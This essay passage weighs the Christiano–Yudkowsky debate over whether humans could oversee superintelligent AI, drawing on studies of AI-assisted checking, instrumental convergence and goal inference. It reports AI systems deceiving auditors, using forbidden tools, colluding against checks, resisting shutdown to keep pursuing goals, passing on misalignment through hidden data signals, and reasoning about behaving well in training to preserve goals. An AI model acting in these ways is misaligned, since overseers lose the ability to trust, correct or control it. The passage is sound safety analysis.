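Christiano thinks AI will get gradually better at research, including research on AI. Yudkowsky often imagines a machine that hides its abilities until it can strike. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. He expects that before any AI could invent a decisive weapon, slightly weaker ones would have done slightly less impressive work for people, including some on alignment.

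He also thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research greatly. METR estimates that by October 2026, AI had come close to doubling the pace of AI research at Anthropic. It is less clear whether AI can also greatly speed up alignment research, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is much harder to measure whether a change has made a future superintelligence safer than whether a new training method raises a test score, so AI may be speeding up the dangerous work more than the protective work.

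Another of Christiano's criticisms applies directly to step 4. Christiano says that Yudkowsky allows for tricks nobody has thought of when he imagines future AI causing trouble, but tends to judge safety research by looking for faults in existing proposals. Future researchers, with AI to help them, will also have ideas that nobody can list today.

This is a fair point about forecasts. If people can't list every attack an AI might make, they can't list every defence either, so a confident prediction that humans would lose needs more support than a long list of attacks. The point is less useful to someone deciding whether to switch on an AI, because they can only use the defences that exist by then.

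### Learning from AlphaZero

AI help is more useful to overseers if checking an idea is easier than inventing it. Christiano thinks checking is much easier in almost every field of research, although he says this isn't part of his central hopes for alignment. If he is right, overseers could use ideas they would never have had themselves.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested something close to this in chess. They used AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing only against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas behind its plans. They kept an idea only if they could teach it to another AI and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Then they found chess positions that illustrated each idea they kept.

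Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's choices and some of its calculations. Finally they tried new positions based on the same ideas. Each player studied three or four ideas, with four positions per idea in each phase. The paper gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of positions:

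| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Altogether, the players matched AlphaZero in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the fourth player improved by only one position, the positions varied in difficulty, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson.

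The players' comments show that a move is much easier to follow than to find. In one position AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's would end up. The detour seems to waste a move, but it draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible four moves later. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why it worked.

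Other ideas were harder to learn. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed part of the plan behind it, then failed on a new position that used the same idea. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have trusted familiar strategies more than the new idea.

A plan in which people review an AI's proposals before acting on them could still work if people can judge a proposal when they see it. The grandmasters' failure to predict AlphaZero's move in three-quarters of the positions would then not matter much. But this ability would not help if the AI acts first, since understanding Kasparov's winning combination after losing to it doesn't change the result.

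A superintelligence's overseers would also have a harder job than the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues threw out the ideas they couldn't teach to another AI and taught the rest to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero also wasn't trying to mislead anybody. An AI with a hidden purpose could propose something that worked exactly as described but also did something else, perhaps by a method its overseers wouldn't recognise even if they saw it, just as someone in the 11th century wouldn't recognise how an air conditioner works.

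### Who checks the helpers

AI helpers could look for hidden purposes that people would miss. Christiano suggests that developers train AI systems to object to one another's proposals, and keep searching until they find a system that raises compelling objections. He says this doesn't rely on the helpers wanting to protect people, because training would select the systems best at finding faults.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AI systems to cooperate against such checks. Christiano thinks this confuses what the systems would want with what training can make them do. But people must recognise good objections to reward them. If they can't, training will favour objections that merely sound convincing. Helpers trained in similar ways may also share a blind spot, as successive versions of KataGo did.

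AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that Christiano is optimistic about verifying AI systems, examining their inner workings and training them on deliberately difficult cases, while MIRI is pessimistic about all three. He says he could change his mind after seeing whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

Using a weak AI as the helper doesn't solve the problem, because although people can check it fairly easily, it may be too weak to counter the AI they are worried about. A helper of nearly equal ability could understand that AI's plans, but its makers would need almost as much evidence to trust it as to trust the AI it was checking.

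The usual answer is for people to check a helper slightly more able than themselves, then use it to help check a slightly better one, and so on. This keeps the gap in ability small at each step, but every step takes time. If checking a new generation takes three months, developers can keep up with one generation a year but not with one a month. A reader of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) thought the hard part would be stopping at an AI that could do research by itself but wasn't yet much more competent than people. Developers would have to resist building the next AI while they checked that one.

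If a helper secretly shared the goal of the AI it was supposed to check, it would use its ability to help that AI, and people would be worse off than if they had worked alone.

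## Whether anyone knows what the AI is trying to achieve

Developers can't simply look up an AI's goals, so they have to worry that a helper AI might have a secret one. This also weakens the forecast that a superintelligence would win, because the forecast depends on knowing its goals. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the consequences of his actions are easiest to predict when he is most creative, but added in brackets, "Providing that you know and understand my goals!"

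In chess, spectators usually know what a player is trying to achieve, because the rules define winning. But suppose a bookmaker has secretly paid a champion to lose to an amateur. A spectator will be sure that the champion will win. The spectator will be right about the champion's skill but wrong about the result, because the champion is using that skill to lose convincingly.

### When the goal is unknown

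Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can still predict that the agent will get what it wants, but this prediction rules out almost no outcomes. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Alice, who likes pepperoni on her pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. If both end up with a pineapple pizza, Alice has steered badly and Bob has steered well. An observer who doesn't know their tastes can't tell which of them was competent.

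It is also too easy to invent a goal after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of coming up, so someone could claim that a powerful mind wanted exactly the sequence that occurred. Yudkowsky proposes inferring a mind's preferences from some of the evidence and using them to predict the rest. A goal is worth assuming only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the goal's own complexity. The coin-flip goal fails this test because it takes as long to write down as the 30 results and doesn't help predict the next flip.

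### Aims that many goals share

Defenders of the argument reply that they can predict a conflict without knowing the AI's final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, another supplement to the book, points out that drivers with many different destinations almost all stop for fuel. Fuel is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would share many such goals, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites him for the claim that "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources".

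Suppose a shop sells ten items, priced at $1, $2 and so on up to $10. A customer wants one of them, and we have a one in ten chance of guessing which. We can be more confident that the customer would rather have $8 to spend than $3, because they could afford five more items and would lose access to none. Staying switched on is similar for an AI, since it could pursue few goals better while switched off. If people need the same resources as the AI, or want to be able to switch it off, their aims conflict with the AI's, as defenders of the argument claim.

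But the extra $5 makes no difference to a customer who wants one of the three cheapest items. That customer would have no reason to fight the shopkeeper for it. Likewise, an AI with a modest goal might need no more than people had already given it. The prediction of conflict is strongest for goals that can never be completely satisfied, such as making as much of something as possible.

Defenders can answer that a superintelligence is never quite certain to achieve even a modest goal, and could take more resources to improve its chances. Taking them would be worthwhile only if it carried little risk. The prediction of conflict therefore depends partly on the capability gap, as the prediction of victory does. An AI only slightly more capable than its opponents might do better by trading with them.

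### The alien machine

Arbital's article on *instrumental convergence* asks readers to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables carrying high-voltage currents. They wouldn't know whether the aliens were making cars or computers. But they would probably conclude that somebody had built the structure for a purpose, because pipes move material well and superconductors move electrical power well, whatever the material and power are for.

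The inference depends on the aliens' goals being somewhat stable. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* explains that rigid pipes make sense when a factory's most efficient layout stays the same over time. If the builders wanted something completely different every second, durable pipes would be useless to them. They couldn't achieve much, and a visitor couldn't detect that they were trying to achieve anything.

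Yudkowsky told a similar story with gears and gleaming chrome. Some readers thought it came close to the old argument that living things must have had a designer, though natural selection has produced gears and electrical conductors without any intelligence. Another reader objected that durability is a sign of good design only in a machine meant to last, and a bomb isn't. Both objections have some force. Yudkowsky could accept the first and say the visitor has found an optimization process, which might or might not be intelligent. The second shows that the visitor is still guessing about the purpose, though the guess covers a great many possible purposes.

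People facing a superintelligence would have a harder task than the visitor, who can already see the pipes. They would have to predict what the AI will build before it builds anything. *Convergent instrumental strategies* attempts this, and its list includes self-replicating interstellar probes, since most of the material an AI could use is far away. That prediction depends on the AI having a goal that benefits from vast amounts of material, a much stronger assumption than the visitor needs, since even aliens with modest goals might need plumbing.

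### Prediction and steering

Observation corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals, so greater intelligence makes only the beliefs easier to predict. The supplement on prediction and steering backs this up by describing how developers score predictions. Suppose an AI believes there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue, and it reports a probability *q*. Developers can score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. By its own beliefs, it can expect a score of

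0.8 × ln *q* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *q*)

This is highest when *q* = 0.8, so the AI does best by reporting what it believes. If its belief is wrong, it will score worse over many days than an AI with a more accurate belief. Developers can tell which AI is more accurate just by looking out of the window, and training on these scores pushes every system towards the same answer.

Observing the world won't show whether an AI should want pepperoni or pineapple on a pizza. Developers can reward an AI for ordering pepperoni, but its score then measures how well it does what they rewarded, which may differ from what they intended. Building an AI only to predict doesn't avoid the problem. The supplement notes that good predictions about physics require experiments, and an AI that needs stronger magnets for an experiment has to plan how to get them.

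A wider capability gap makes the AI more likely to achieve its goal, but it doesn't make that goal any clearer. Deep Blue's programmers could read its goal in its code. The makers of a much more capable trained network might be more confident that it would achieve its goal but less sure what the goal was.

The supplement also uses a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Roughly, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others either behaves inefficiently or acts as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The theorem doesn't specify which utility function an agent has, and it allows for an inefficient agent with no consistent goal.

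In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they were probably sour. In the supplement's version, a rabbit then offers to fetch them for a very small price, and the fox refuses. If the fox wanted the grapes, it turned down a bargain, and if it didn't, it wasted energy jumping. An observer who assumed that the fox had one fixed attitude to grapes would mispredict at least one of these choices.

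### What trained models pursue

Critics of the chess comparison think that AI may be more like the fox than like Kasparov. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking whether models make the same mistakes each time, as they would if they were consistently pursuing the wrong goal. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included science questions and programming. In most of the experiments, a model attempted each task at least 30 times. Hägele and colleagues then divided its errors into two parts:

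error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. For programming, the error depended on which tests each attempt passed. A test that the model always fails adds 1 to the error, all of it from bias. A test that it passes half the time adds 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias squared and 0.25 is variance.

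Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. This was true even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. The effect of a model's size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but at least as inconsistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

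This is reasonable evidence about how these models fail, but inconsistent errors don't show that an agent has no goal. If a model passes a programming test nine times in ten, its error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance. By this measure, 90% of its error is incoherent, even though it usually passes. Similarly, Kasparov beat almost everybody, though he presumably didn't make the same blunder every time he met a given position.

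An AI might also be able to reduce its own variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over as many as 32 attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging often won't work for actions in the world, because an AI can't undo them and try again. But it could still compare 32 plans before acting on one.

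Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that when developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other kinds of error shrink. Yudkowsky's fear about the machine that fills the galaxy with smiling faces would then apply again.

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives more direct evidence that a model's aims depend on context. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. Apollo reports that the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements or broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it deceived less often than the earlier model o3. Its behaviour depended significantly on the goals in its system prompt, the instructions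 that a developer writes before a conversation begins. Anyone trying to predict such a model's aims would need to know what goals its current prompt contained, as well as how its makers had trained it.

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes this "emergent misalignment". In one experiment, researchers made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned in this way and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code that covers murder. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. A developer who read those sequences carefully would have found only harmless-looking numbers, so inspecting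 training data isn't a reliable way to learn what goals a model will have.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change affects answers to some questions much more than others, which makes it hard to describe as one new goal replacing an old one. By recording a model's internal activity as it processed the questions before the narrow training, they could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

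A finding from October 2026 gives the defenders more support. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For example, it considered that if it did something bad now, training might make that behaviour more likely in future. The researchers noticed this while reviewing ordinary tests of the model for Apollo Research. They hadn't tried to produce this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

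Part of what an agent must do to protect a goal over time is consider how its present choices will shape its later aims, which the fox in the fable never does. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model could behave well during training to keep such goals from changing, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about what it would do later. But they saw the reasoning only occasionally, and their best guess is that it grew out of a habit of working out what training rewards. The reasoning doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 has a single lasting goal.

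### What would count as knowing the goal

The reader who compared Kasparov to a thermostat in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* suggested a way to recognise a device's goal without seeing inside it. If the result stays the same while the device's actions vary, we can tell that it is controlling something. People could therefore test a theory about an AI's goal by putting different obstacles in its way, in settings unlike its training, and checking whether it keeps finding new routes to the same result.

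Suppose an AI pursues the predicted goal in 3,000 varied trials without exception. If the trials are a fair sample, we can be about 95% confident that exceptions occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. That would be enough to predict what a hostile AI would try to do, since an opponent that pursued its goal 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent enough to be dangerous. It would be much less reassuring to the makers of a Friendly AI, because an AI that made a million important decisions could still depart from its goal nearly 1,000 times.

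The harder condition is that the trials must be a fair sample. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned so much about what a test would reward that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested. A model could also recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Its answers would then reflect a mistaken guess about what the examiners wanted. Even if a model never suspected a test, a trial could not give it a real opportunity to take control of the world, which is the situation where its goal matters most.

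Evidence from inside the network might help if researchers could find something there that worked like Deep Blue's scoring rule and show that changing it changed what the AI pursued. Zhang and colleagues took a modest step in this direction by using models' internal activity, but so far this has only predicted how models answer test questions.
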